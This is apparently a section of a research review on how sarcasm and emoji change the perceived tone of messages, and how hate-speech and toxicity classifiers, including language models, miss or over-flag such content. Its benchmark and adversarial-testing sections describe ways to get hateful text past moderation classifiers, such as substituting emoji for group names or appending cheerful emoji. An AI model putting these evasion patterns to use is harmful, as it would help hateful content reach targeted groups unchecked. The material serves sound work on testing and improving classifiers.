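Teenagers may not read a smile as sincere. In *Adolescent Emoji Use in Text-Based Messaging*, which reports on focus groups from 2025, one participant found 🙂 "kind of creepy" and usually used it sarcastically, preferring a smile with closed eyes to show happiness. This is only one teenager's view, but most of the groups mentioned ironic uses of emoji notably more often than sincere ones. Thompson and Filik studied typed emoticons about a decade earlier, and their participants were mostly adults, so the difference could be due to age, changing fashion or the symbols themselves. A classifier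 that learned from older posts that a smile means sincerity could misread younger users for any of these reasons.

Thompson and Filik also told their participants to make their intentions clear. Someone who wants to be able to deny an insult has the opposite aim and may well leave out the wink, so the lack of a sarcasm marker is weak evidence that a remark is sincere.

Even writers who want readers to notice their sarcasm overestimate how well it comes across. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to believe they communicated better by e-mail than they did. The researchers favour the explanation that writers "hear" the intended tone in their own sentence and have trouble imagining it without that tone. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the research, participants who first read their sarcastic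 message aloud in a neutral voice judged more accurately how likely recipients were to miss the sarcasm. People who had just watched a joke performed live were more likely to overestimate how funny it would seem in an e-mail.

The same problem could affect researchers who write sarcastic sentences to test classifiers. Because they know which sentences are meant as insults, they may overestimate how obvious the insults are. If readers without that knowledge also miss an insult, the sentence is a poor test of what the classifier should have caught.

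Writers can make their tone explicit by adding a tag. Macmillan Learning's *On Tone Indicators* lists "/s" for sarcasm, "/j" for joking, "/hj" for half joking, "/srs" for serious and "/lh" for light-hearted, and describes such tags as especially useful to neurodivergent people who may not always understand tone. A tag is more explicit than a wink, at least for readers who know what it means. If a chatbot answered news of a deleted thesis with "Brilliant tidying /s", it could not later claim to have meant the praise. However, a tag shows only how the writer wants readers to take the remark. Anyone can put "/j" after an insult they mean, so a classifier shouldn't treat the tag as proof that the remark is harmless. None of the experiments described here tested how well readers understand such tags.

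### Whether sarcasm softens criticism or sharpens it

Since sarcasm can add scorn to criticism, one might expect sarcastic criticism to hurt more than the plain kind. The experiment by Filik and colleagues with clear contexts counts against assuming this. They wrote 48 scenarios and varied both the situation and the comment. In one scenario Jenny has put on a lot of weight, and Tanya texts her either "I see the diet is going well" or "I see the diet is going badly". In the other versions Jenny has lost weight, so the first comment becomes sincere praise and the second becomes sarcastic praise. The students rated how the recipient would feel, from 1 (very negative) to 8 (very positive). The group that saw some of the comments with a typed wink gave these average ratings:

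| Comment | Without wink | With wink |
|---|---|---|
| Literal criticism | 2.48 | 3.25 |
| Sarcastic criticism | 3.31 | 3.66 |
| Sarcastic praise | 4.81 | 5.45 |
| Literal praise | 6.76 | 6.62 |

Without the wink, students expected sarcastic criticism to feel 0.83 points less bad than literal criticism, and sarcastic praise to feel less good than literal praise. Both results fit the psychologists Dews and Winner's tinge hypothesis that the literal meaning of a sarcastic remark colours the intended one. The pattern was the same in the ambiguous conversations, but that comparison is less controlled because the researchers sorted comments into sarcastic and literal by each student's own rating.

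Adding a wink to literal criticism raised its rating by 0.77 points, almost as much as phrasing the criticism sarcastically did. The wink therefore makes open criticism milder, but it can also make a pleasant remark in an ambiguous conversation look like criticism. A classifier that always treated a wink as friendly, or always as hostile, would get one of these cases wrong.

The situation had a much larger effect than the phrasing. "I see the diet is going well" is sarcastic criticism if Jenny has gained weight and literal praise if she has lost it. Ratings of the same words used in these two ways differed by 3.45 points on average, about four times the gap between sarcastic and literal criticism. The average for sarcastic criticism was still well below 4.5, the middle of the scale. Students expected it to feel bad, though less bad than literal criticism, so the result is no reason to exempt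 sarcasm from a policy against belittling people.

Other researchers, Leggitt and Gibbs, found in rating studies that sarcasm provoked stronger negative emotions than literal criticism did, notably anger, disgust and contempt. One explanation is that a sarcastic remark both criticises the person and reveals hostility towards them. Filik and other colleagues had earlier measured how quickly people pushed or pulled a lever in response to comments, and found larger reactions to sarcastic ones.

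Filik and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. The lever task may have captured an immediate reaction that fades by the time people give a considered rating. Or the harshness of the remarks may matter, since some studies that found a sharpening effect deliberately used very harsh sarcasm.

*Emotional responses to irony and emoticons in written language*, by Thompson, Mackenzie and colleagues, found little support for the idea that sarcasm stings more at first. The researchers attached electrodes to people's fingers and faces to measure arousal and the activity of the muscles used for smiling and frowning. The analysis included 47 participants, who each read 160 short stories that ended in an ironic or literal comment, with or without the emoticon :p. If sarcasm stings more at first, participants should have reacted more negatively to ironic criticism than to literal criticism.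 Instead they frowned slightly less and smiled more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Irony had no significant effect on arousal either. The emoticon had clearer effects, raising arousal and making participants smile more and frown less.

The smiles are hard to interpret because participants were reading about other people. In one story, Susie admits that she hasn't been to the gym all week, and Linda texts back "You're so motivated". A bystander might smile at that even if Susie would not. The rating experiments have a similar weakness because they ask participants to guess how the recipient feels. Filik and colleagues acknowledge that people rate sarcasm differently depending on whether they take the victim's perspective or the aggressor's.

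There is reasonably good evidence that sarcasm softens mild remarks between acquaintances. It is not yet clear whether it also softens harsh contempt, which is what a safety classifier most needs to catch. A moderation policy should therefore judge a remark by what it conveys about its target, without treating sarcasm in itself as aggravating or mitigating.

### Age, culture and relationship

Readers differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Garcia, Țurcan and colleagues, in *Emoji as a Tool to Aid the Comprehension of Written Sarcasm*, compared 48 adults aged 18 to 28 with 48 aged 65 to 81, all native English speakers. In one scenario, Sky notices that Erin looks scruffy at a party and texts her "I see you made an effort". Participants rated how Erin would interpret the message, on a scale coded from 1 (literally) to 8 (sarcastically). For sarcastic criticism without an emoji, the younger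 group averaged 5.89 and the older group 4.47, close to the middle of the scale. With a wink emoji, the two groups averaged almost the same, 6.37 and 6.38.

The wink closed the gap but also made sincere comments seem less sincere. Among older participants, the average for literal criticism rose from 1.57 to 3.39. Garcia and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which a typed wink influenced only younger readers. Its comments were fully ambiguous, so there was no correct answer and choosing the sarcastic reading was a preference.

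Garcia and colleagues asked separately whether the recipient would think the sender was being sarcastic. For literal criticism with a wink, both age groups averaged 4.52, just above the middle of the scale. But they rated the message's meaning much closer to the literal end, at 3.01 for the younger group and 3.39 for the older. Participants apparently thought the message could sound sarcastic and still mean roughly what it said. People labelling a dataset may make the same distinction, so asking them whether a text is sarcastic is a poor way to find out whether they think it belittles someone.

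Culture may reverse the effect of an emoji. In *How emojis and relationships shape sarcasm perception in computer-mediated communication*, Xue and Lee (2025) had 127 Chinese participants rate the sarcasm, unfriendliness and humour of ambiguous replies in 36 scenarios, which combined six emoji conditions, three kinds of relationship, and positive or negative wording. The "unamused" face effectively signalled sarcastic criticism. The wink tended to make positive replies seem less sarcastic, contrary to the findings from Western participants. The smiling face, the smirk and the tears of joy had limited effects and left the meaning ambiguous.

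Xue and Lee attribute the result for the wink to culture, but they tested only Chinese participants and used different messages from the British experiments. The change from typed characters to emoji probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Garcia and colleagues also used an emoji, and their English-speaking participants found praise more sarcastic with it. Language skills could add further variation, since many chatbot users read in a second language. *The Effect of Emojis on L2 Irony Processing for Chinese EFL Learners* (2026) describes irony as particularly demanding for second-language readers because they have to combine the words with social and cultural knowledge.

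In Xue and Lee's experiment, the relationship between sender and receiver also affected how people felt about the messages. Thompson and Filik used only conversations between friends and warn that emoticons may work differently in other relationships. It is unclear which relationship a chatbot user would have in mind. Some users treat the chatbot as a companion and might enjoy being teased, but someone reporting a stolen card to a bank's chatbot probably would not.

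These differences affect the labels that developers use to train and test classifiers. Suppose that 80% of younger readers and 40% of older readers see an insult in a certain reply, and that three people label it by majority vote. Three randomly chosen younger readers would label it an insult 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and three older readers 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). Majority voting can therefore widen a difference between groups, in this invented example from 40 percentage points to 54. A classifier trained on the younger panel's labels would then seem to raise false alarms when tested on the older panel's labels.

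Developers could keep each labeller's vote and recruit labellers who resemble the people who will use the chatbot. They would still have to decide how many readers must see an insult before it counts as harmful. If one user in five would feel humiliated by a reply, a majority vote would usually label it harmless, but the operator of a mental health service might reasonably want to block it.

### Emoji in chatbot replies

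Recent experiments on chatbots' emoji have mostly tested whether they please customers. *Are emojis better?* (2025) uses recordings of brain activity to study emoji in service replies from generative AI, mainly their effect on user satisfaction. It cites earlier evidence that humorous emoji make customers more willing to use a chatbot again after a service failure, and that emoji can raise satisfaction by making the chatbot feel closer. *The Impact of Chatbot Response Strategies and Emojis Usage* (2025) examines whether response strategies and emoji influence people's intention to buy. Neither experiment was designed to test whether a friendly emoji can hide an insult or make one worse.

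The experiments do suggest why a company might want its chatbot to use emoji routinely. If an operator instructs a chatbot to end every reply with a smile, the smile will follow kind and belittling remarks alike, so it provides no information about a particular reply's tone and a classifier should ignore it. Users who don't know about the instruction may still interpret the smile as they would a friend's, and it could soften an insult or make it look smug.

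We cannot tell from the experiments with human senders how chatbot users would react. The researchers mostly wrote short messages themselves so that they could change one feature at a time. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a wink, but such messages may be clearer and milder than what people meet in practice. Participants also read single remarks addressed to somebody else, whereas a chatbot user asks about her own life and may receive dozens of replies in the same tone over several weeks.

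The researchers also did not measure harm. A rating of 3.31 out of 8 is a student's guess about an imaginary person's feelings, and a smaller frown lasts only a second or two. Neither can show whether a remark would put someone off applying for a job. Sarcasm from a chatbot might hurt less than sarcasm from a friend if the user thinks nobody is there to despise her, or it might hurt more if she takes it as an impartial assessment.

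A more informative experiment would have volunteers ask about a real decision they faced. The researchers could give them the same mildly belittling reply with or without an emoji, tell some that it came from a chatbot and others that it came from a person, and check a week later what they had decided. The researchers would need to choose the remarks carefully and explain the deception afterwards, and they could not ethically test the harshest remarks.

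## Test suites that put emoji into hateful sentences

Readers often disagree about what an emoji means, so it is hard to tell when a classifier has misjudged one. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing short sentences whose label hardly anyone would dispute and checking whether classifiers get at least those right. Most of this work concerns hate speech, meaning attacks on people for a characteristic such as religion, race or gender. The test sentences imitate social media posts, not chatbot replies.

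### Functional testing

Software engineers often use functional testing, in which they give a program inputs for which they know the correct output, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted this to language software with CheckList, a method in which developers list the abilities their program needs, such as handling negation, and write tests for each. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

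Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate speech in *HateCheck*. Researchers had usually measured a classifier's accuracy on part of a labelled dataset held back from training. That average can hide which kinds of sentence the classifier gets wrong. It can also overstate how well the classifier works, because a kind of hate missing from the training posts will probably be missing from the test posts too. *HateCheck* instead covers 29 "functionalities", each a specific kind of hateful or harmless sentence that a classifier should label correctly.

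Many of the sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite labels. For example, a classifier should flag a sentence that expresses hatred of women and pass the same sentence about pizza. A classifier that reacts only to the word "hate" will flag both, so to get both right it has to take account of the words that differ.

### The design of HatemojiCheck

HateCheck has no emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built HatemojiCheck, a counterpart for hate expressed with emoji. To find out how people use emoji to express hate, they reviewed earlier research, searched Twitter for two weeks for suspicious combinations of emoji and words, and sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into types, settling on seven. They then wrote 88 sentence templates and filled the gaps with 36 emoji and six target groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people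 and Muslims), which produced 2,126 hateful sentences with emoji.

They also made 1,804 control sentences by editing the templates slightly, in three ways:

- Replace the group with something that hate speech rules do not protect, such as accountants, spiders or pizza. The sentence becomes harmless.
- Reverse the sentiment, for instance from hating a group to loving it. This also makes the sentence harmless.
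- Remove the emoji, or replace it with a word that means the same. In six of the seven types the sentence stays hateful.

Three trained annotators labelled all 3,930 sentences. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 289 that the annotators had disagreed about or considered unrealistic, and replaced 119 of them.

### Perspective and the names of groups

The main commercial system in the study was Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service. Kirk and colleagues used its score for attacks on identity and counted any sentence that scored above 0.5 as flagged. The table gives its accuracy on the hateful sentences, which equals its recall because all of them are hateful. The last column is for the control sentences without emoji.

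| What the emoji does | Sentences | With emoji | Without emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb | 300 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Replaces the group's name | 120 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Replaces an insult or an expression of disgust | 260 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Replaces two of these | 288 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Replaces letters inside a word | 430 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Adds cheer to an openly hateful sentence | 440 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
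| Adds hostility to a neutral sentence | 288 | 0.73 | (harmless) |

Perspective caught only 14% of the sentences in which an emoji stood for the targeted group. It caught none of the 288 in which emoji replaced two words, usually including the group's name. It classified the same kinds of sentence almost perfectly when they were written entirely in words.

Some of the high scores overstate how well a classifier detects threatening emoji. Perspective flagged 94% of sentences that used an emoji to threaten a group named in words. When Kirk and colleagues replaced the threatening emoji with a respectful one, it still flagged 80%. When they kept the threat but aimed it at people such as bigots, it flagged 6%. The result therefore depended much more on the target than on the emoji. A score for identity attacks should depend on whether the sentence mentions a protected group, but friendly sentences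 should not score high enough to be flagged this often.

Perspective's accuracy on the whole suite was 0.69. A program that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.68, because about two thirds of them are hateful.

Two academic classifiers did even worse, at 0.58 and 0.55. Both used BERT, an older language model that by default converts every emoji into the same placeholder for unknown symbols, so classifiers built this way cannot tell a heart from a knife. Even if they could tell emoji apart, one of the two would have had few examples to learn from. Its training data contained 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hateful, and only 7.4% of the hateful tweets, or about 106, contained an emoji.

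Newer moderation services also rely on group names. In their 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often used words such as "black" to predict hate, and that they wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate.

### When only the emoji makes the sentence hateful

The last row of the table is the most relevant to implied harm. "My new manager is a woman" is ordinary news, but if the writer adds a hostile emoji, a reader will infer that the writer objects to having a woman as a manager. The words don't express this objection, and the emoji doesn't specify what the writer dislikes, so the reader has to infer it from the two together.

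Perspective's accuracy of 0.73 on these sentences looks respectable until one compares it with the controls. Here are the shares that it flagged:

| Sentence | Correct label | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New manager belongs to the group, hostile emoji | Hateful | 288 | 73% |
| New manager belongs to the group, no emoji | Harmless | 60 | 65% |
| New manager belongs to the group, positive emoji | Harmless | 60 | 53% |
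| New manager is a cat-lover, hostile emoji | Harmless | 48 | 0% |

(The manager is one example; there are ten templates.)

Perspective flagged 65% of the neutral sentences without emoji, and adding the hostile emoji raised this by only eight percentage points, so it was mostly reacting to the mention of the group. On a test with equal numbers of hateful sentences and neutral ones without emoji, Perspective would label 54% correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

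The classifier did not ignore the emoji completely, since it flagged sentences with a hostile emoji 20 percentage points more often than those with a positive one. A threshold above 0.5 might have separated the hostile versions from the neutral ones better, but Kirk and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the size of that effect is unknown. The comparison between rows is also slightly rough because each template appears with three to five hostile emoji but only once per group without any.

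Without the control sentences, a developer might have concluded that Perspective could interpret most hostile emoji. Any test of implied harm that contains only harmful examples can mislead in the same way. For example, a classifier that flagged every reply about a job application would catch the insult in "I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂", but this would not be evidence that it could detect the implied ridicule.

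### Training on sentences written to fool the model

Kirk and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by building a dataset called HatemojiBuild. They started with a classifier trained on 468,928 older posts and four rounds of difficult text. It did well on hate in plain words but had seen few emoji. Ten trained annotators spent a week writing sentences with emoji that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and two other annotators checked each label. The writer then changed either the emoji or a few words in each sentence to make a second sentence with the opposite label. The researchers retrained the classifier on the results, and the annotators spent the next week trying to fool the new version. After three rounds, the dataset had 5,912 examples, half of them hateful.

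In the first week the annotators fooled the classifier with more than 60% of their original sentences. After the first retraining their success rate fell by 24 points, and after the second by only one more. The F1 scores follow the same course:

| Classifier | F1, emoji | F1, plain text | Accuracy, HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| After round 1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
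| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| After round 3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first round of about 2,000 examples, about 1,600 of which were used for training. The researchers repeated those examples 100 times in the training data so that the older posts would not outweigh them. Performance on plain text fell by about 0.01.

The jump from 0.49 to 0.77 somewhat overstates the improvement. Annotators wrote a third of the sentences in the emoji test specifically to fool the original classifier, so it was bound to score badly. The rise from 0.78 to 0.88 on HatemojiCheck is a fairer measure because nobody wrote those sentences with a particular classifier in mind. Kirk and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences between the three later classifiers may be due to chance.

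The new classifiers were much better at detecting hate when emoji stood in for words. Recall rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on sentences with an emoji for the group's name, and from 0.03 to between 0.70 and 0.79 on sentences with two words replaced by emoji. The classifiers also learned to distinguish the tone of emoji to some extent. After the first round, the classifier flagged 99% of the neutral sentences with a hostile emoji and 15% of those with a positive one.

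But the classifier still flagged 55% of the same sentences without emoji, and the two later versions flagged even more. This may be because every new training example contained an emoji. The annotators made pairs by swapping emoji or changing words, but not by deleting the emoji, so the classifier had no examples of a sentence losing its hostility when the emoji was removed. If that is right, developers who want a classifier to learn what an emoji contributes should also train it on the same sentence without the emoji.

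Retraining also made the classifier miss some openly hateful sentences that ended with a cheerful emoji. The original version had caught all of them, while the retrained versions caught between 85% and 90%. A classifier can't be misled by emoji it ignores, but once it starts to use them as evidence, it may count a cheerful one in favour of a plainly hateful sentence.

The annotators changed tactics over the three weeks. At first they had most success with emoji that replaced either the names of groups or letters in slurs. By the last round the classifier had learned these tricks, and the annotators turned to irony, satire and mockery. Kirk and colleagues labelled some hateful entries "animosity", meaning that a reader has to infer the negative meaning. These made up 7% of the hateful entries in the first round, 22% in the second and 28% in the third.

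The gains came while most of the hate was fairly direct, and they stopped as more of it became implied. This could mean that a few thousand examples can teach a classifier new vocabulary but not irony. It could also have a simpler explanation, that any kind of extra training would have brought diminishing returns. Separate scores for animosity would help to decide between the two, but Kirk and colleagues left the comparison by type of hate to later work.

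### Emoji as words and emoji as tone

These results mix two problems. In five of the seven types, which account for 1,398 of the 2,126 hateful sentences with emoji, the emoji replaces a word or part of one. The harm is explicit once a reader translates the emoji. A classifier that misses such a sentence lacks vocabulary, as it would with a foreign word, and a list of emoji meanings might be enough to help.

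An emoji that sets tone can't be translated in this way. It changes how the reader takes the rest of the sentence, and its effect may vary from one sentence to another. A practical test is to try replacing the emoji with a word. If a knife emoji stands in for a verb, "stab" can replace it without changing the sentence's meaning. But no single word can replace the hostile emoji after "My new manager is a woman", and deleting it removes the hostility.

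By this criterion, the remaining two types are about tone, but one of them adds cheerful emoji to sentences that are already openly hateful. Only the 288 sentences with appended hostile emoji, 14% of the 2,126, test whether a classifier can detect harm that the words do not convey. Perspective's score of zero when emoji replaced two words provides very little evidence on whether safety classifiers miss irony or insinuation.

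Even those 288 sentences are easier to classify than the job reply. They contain an openly hostile emoji, so a classifier could do well by looking for a mention of a group together with a sign of disapproval. The job reply contains neither, and it would not count as hate in HatemojiCheck because it belittles one person for being unqualified, not for belonging to a group.

In real posts, emoji seem to be used more often for tone. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Language of Harm*, collected 9,285 offensive tweets and used GPT-4 to label each emoji's function. Few emoji were offensive in themselves. Most intensified the offence, softened it or were unrelated to it, and many of the most frequent emoji appeared in all three categories. A classifier therefore can't rely on a fixed list of good and bad emoji. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) likewise warns that moderation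 systems that give each emoji one fixed score will misread irony, flagging some harmless sarcasm and missing some that is harmful.

The tweets in Zhou and colleagues' collection are not a representative sample of offensive tweets, because the researchers kept only those that an existing classifier rated at least 50% likely to be offensive. They then had GPT-4 check those tweets. The collection therefore excludes any veiled insult that the classifier missed. If many of those insults ended with a smiling emoji, a new classifier trained on data collected this way could learn to treat that emoji as a sign that text is safe.

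There is some direct evidence that emoji help classifiers detect implied hate in real posts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six small classifiers on Bangla posts and tested them on about 200 new posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The best classifier was 88% accurate on explicit hate and 63% accurate on implied hate. Removing the emoji before classification reduced F1 from 0.75 to 0.63, and translating them into words improved detection of implied hate by up to 12%. These figures are imprecise because the test set was so small, and they do not separate emoji used as words from emoji used for tone. Still, the results are evidence against the common practice of deleting emoji when cleaning text.

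### Language models and guard models

A general language model caught most of the hateful sentences in the categories Perspective handled worst. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a definition of hate speech and asked it to say yes or no to whether each HatemojiCheck sentence was hateful. It caught 98% of the sentences in which an emoji replaced the group's name, compared with 14% for Perspective, and 74% of those with two replacements, of which Perspective had caught none.

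Its results on appended emoji were just as different. It flagged 85% of the neutral sentences with a hostile emoji and only 3% of the same sentences without one, so the emoji caused the difference. This is the best evidence from any of these suites that a language model can detect hostility that depends on tone, at least when the tone is obvious.

The model caught 99% of openly hateful sentences without an emoji, but only 64% when they were followed by a cheerful one, such as a smile or a pair of raised hands. The retrained classifiers had shown a milder version of the same weakness. Because the hate in these sentences is explicit, the model did not need to infer anything to catch it. A chatbot whose operator tells it to end every reply with a smile might trigger this kind of error constantly.

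The model also labelled 60% of emoji threats against unprotected targets, such as bigots, as hate speech. These labels were wrong under the definition of hate speech in its instructions, but they would be useful to an operator who wants to block all threats.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and its successors may no longer make these mistakes. Kirk and colleagues also published HatemojiCheck in full, so newer models may have seen the sentences and their labels during training, which would make a high score weaker evidence of skill. More recent tests have used other material. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, found that most of nine language models detected a smaller share of toxic Chinese text when emoji replaced words. *EMODIS* (2025) found that language models were much worse than people at using context to interpret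 ambiguous emoji, but it did not ask them to detect harm. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) explored toxicity detection with emotes, the custom pictures that viewers post in chats on the streaming site Twitch.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run guard models on HatemojiCheck or any similar set of hateful sentences with emoji. Researchers still use functional tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran the 3,728 cases of HateCheck on four current language models in November 2026, but those cases contain only words. Developers build guard models from language models, so most guard models can probably interpret common emoji. It is not known whether a cheerful emoji can stop them from flagging a hateful sentence, but testing this would take little work because the sentences and labels already exist.

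Results on HatemojiCheck would apply mainly to posts. The test consists of short English sentences with no conversation around them. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a minimum standard, so a good score rules out specific weaknesses but doesn't show that a classifier works in general. People sometimes replace words with emoji to get a post past moderators. A chatbot has less reason to do this unless a user asks for it, so emoji used for tone probably matter more in its replies.

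Functional testing could cover such replies if researchers varied the user's question as well as the emoji. The job reply would need four versions. The user would ask either whether to apply for the job or whether to send her unhappy former colleagues a funny video of her dog, and the reply to each question would appear once with the smile and once without it. A good classifier would flag both job versions and pass both dog versions. If it passed all four, it would have missed the implied insult. If it flagged the job reply only when the smile was absent, the emoji would have caused it to miss the insult. If it flagged all four, it would be judging the reply's wording without using the question.

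A suite of ironic replies would be harder to label than HatemojiCheck. Functional tests need sentences with undisputed labels, and Kirk and colleagues replaced the ambiguous ones. Doing the same with ironic replies would remove many of the most important cases, because people disagree about them. Researchers could instead ask many readers about each reply, record the share who see an insult, and check whether the classifier's scores rise and fall with that share.

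## Sarcastic hate in real posts

Test suites leave out sentences whose meaning people dispute, which removes most sarcasm. To test classifiers on sarcastic hate, researchers have to collect real posts and decide which ones are hateful. Most of these collections cover attacks on ethnic or religious groups, and none contains chatbot replies.

### Labelling hate and sarcasm separately

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish site where users post short entries under a shared title. They labelled each entry twice, once for hate and once for sarcasm:

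| | Plain | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 154 | 94 |
| Harmless | 124 | 107 |

The plain and sarcastic entries come from the same site and cover the same topics. So if a classifier does well on plain hate and badly on sarcastic hate, the unfamiliar website is unlikely to be the reason. The harmless sarcastic entries serve as controls, like the control sentences in HatemojiCheck. They show whether a classifier is reacting to hatred or only to sarcasm.

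For each sarcastic entry, the labellers had to work out what the writer meant and then judge whether that meaning was hostile to a group. Under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, one writer calls them brothers, says the war has tired them out and asks, "shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little bit?" The labellers marked this entry as hateful even though its words are kind. Another title asks whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, and someone answers that minibus and taxi drivers do. That entry is sarcastic but harmless, and a classifier that flagged it would be removing a joke about a conspiracy theory.

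### Missed hate and wrongly flagged jokes

Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested four small fine-tuned classifiers and two general language models. The small classifiers were made by fine-tuning BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa separately on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and a set of tweets collected by Mayda and others. The general models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received a written definition of hate speech but no examples. Every classifier received the title along with the entry.

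The last two columns of this table follow from the accuracy and recall that Metin and Keküllüoğlu report:

| Classifier | Plain hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | Harmless plain flagged | Harmless sarcastic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
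| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The fine-tuned classifiers caught about half as much sarcastic hate as plain hate. Their false alarm rates barely changed, except for one that roughly doubled. Chance in training does not explain these misses. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each classifier five times from different random starting points, and all twenty resulting versions missed the same 23 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. The missed entries often contained mock praise, apparent approval or an implied threat.

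GPT-4.1 caught 82% of the sarcastic hate, but that figure may overstate its grasp of sarcasm, because it also flagged 55% of the harmless sarcastic entries, about twice its rate on harmless plain ones. Its precision fell from 0.83 on plain entries to 0.57 on sarcastic ones. The sarcastic half contains a slightly smaller share of hate, but that alone would have lowered precision only to about 0.77. At least one of the two language models wrongly flagged 77 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, and both flagged 46 of them. Many of these entries were political comments or criticism.

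High recall therefore doesn't prove that a model understands sarcasm. A program that flagged every sarcastic entry would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.64, close to the F1 scores of GPT-4.1 (0.67) and Llama (0.62). A better measure is how much more often a classifier flags hateful sarcasm than harmless sarcasm. This gap was 27 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 23 for BERTurk trained on SU-HS. With about a hundred entries in each group, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage in catching sarcastic hate came from flagging both kinds of sarcastic entries more often. On plain entries, its gap was 73 points.

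The language models may have interpreted some of these jokes correctly and still flagged them. Their instructions counted content as hate if it "targets" a group because of its identity, and a model could stretch that to cover harsh criticism of a government. The instructions also didn't mention sarcasm, whereas the labellers had detailed guidance on it. The models had to give a short reason with each verdict, so reading those reasons systematically might show which flags came from misunderstood jokes and which came from an overly broad definition of hate.

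Sarcasm alone also may not explain the fine-tuned classifiers' misses. In the published example of plain hate, the writer insults Afghans and Pakistanis and swears at them to leave. If plain hate generally contains more hostile words than sarcastic hate, the classifiers may have failed because those words were absent, not because of the irony. They might do just as badly on hate that is polite and sincere. Researchers could check by rewriting each sarcastic entry as a mildly worded, literal statement of the same view and running the classifiers again.

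### A newer detector on Reddit posts

GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent language model, made both kinds of error in a study of arguments about AI. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to label toxic posts from 25 Reddit communities. To check its labels, three people labelled a random sample of 766 posts, about half of them from communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and marked 112 as toxic. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers insults to individuals, whereas SarcasTraps excludes those.

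The model missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts. Ten used sarcasm or mild derision towards a person or group, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often by calling it "slop". The model also wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 harmless posts. Seven of those were jokes, satire, quotations or writers' remarks about themselves. Thirteen criticised AI products or companies with swearing or other strong words, so blunt language caused more false alarms than humour did.

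Ten out of 24 does not show how often the model misses sarcastic or mildly derisive posts, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many it caught. Missing ten would be a severe failure if the sample contained 12 such toxic posts, but if it contained 50, the model would have missed them about as often as other toxic posts. Some misses may also be due to policy, because the prompt told the model to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default.

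With the same instructions, GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, so an operator choosing by recall would have chosen it. But half of the posts it flagged were harmless, which is roughly 110 false alarms, compared with 32 for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Irony among other kinds of implied hate

An older collection seems to suggest that irony is one of the easier kinds of implied hate to detect. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, gathered tweets from accounts of American hate groups and removed those that an existing classifier or a list of offensive words identified as openly abusive. Expert labellers then sorted the implicitly hateful tweets into six main types. The table shows how many tweets of each type the researchers found at first, how many they had after enlarging the collection, and how many of the test examples their best classifier missed:

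| Type of implied hate | At first | Enlarged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, such as praise for hate groups | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| White grievance, casting the majority as the victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Claims that a group is inferior | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Veiled threats and intimidation | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

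The three types with the lowest miss rates are also the ones the researchers enlarged most. They trained a classifier on the first batch, used it to pick likely examples from unlabelled tweets, and took others from two existing datasets. Experts then labelled the additions. ElSherief and colleagues warn that examples picked by a classifier may be easier to classify, and that those from other datasets can contain accidental cues. Irony that is hard for a classifier to recognise would seldom have entered the collection this way, so the 9.3% probably understates how much a classifier would miss in ordinary posts.

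ElSherief and colleagues also read 100 of the hateful tweets that the classifier missed, and 15 involved irony. Based on the sizes and miss rates in the table, only about five should have come from the irony type. The likely explanation is that irony also appears in tweets that belong mainly to another type, since people can use it to express any type of hate, including grievances and stereotypes.

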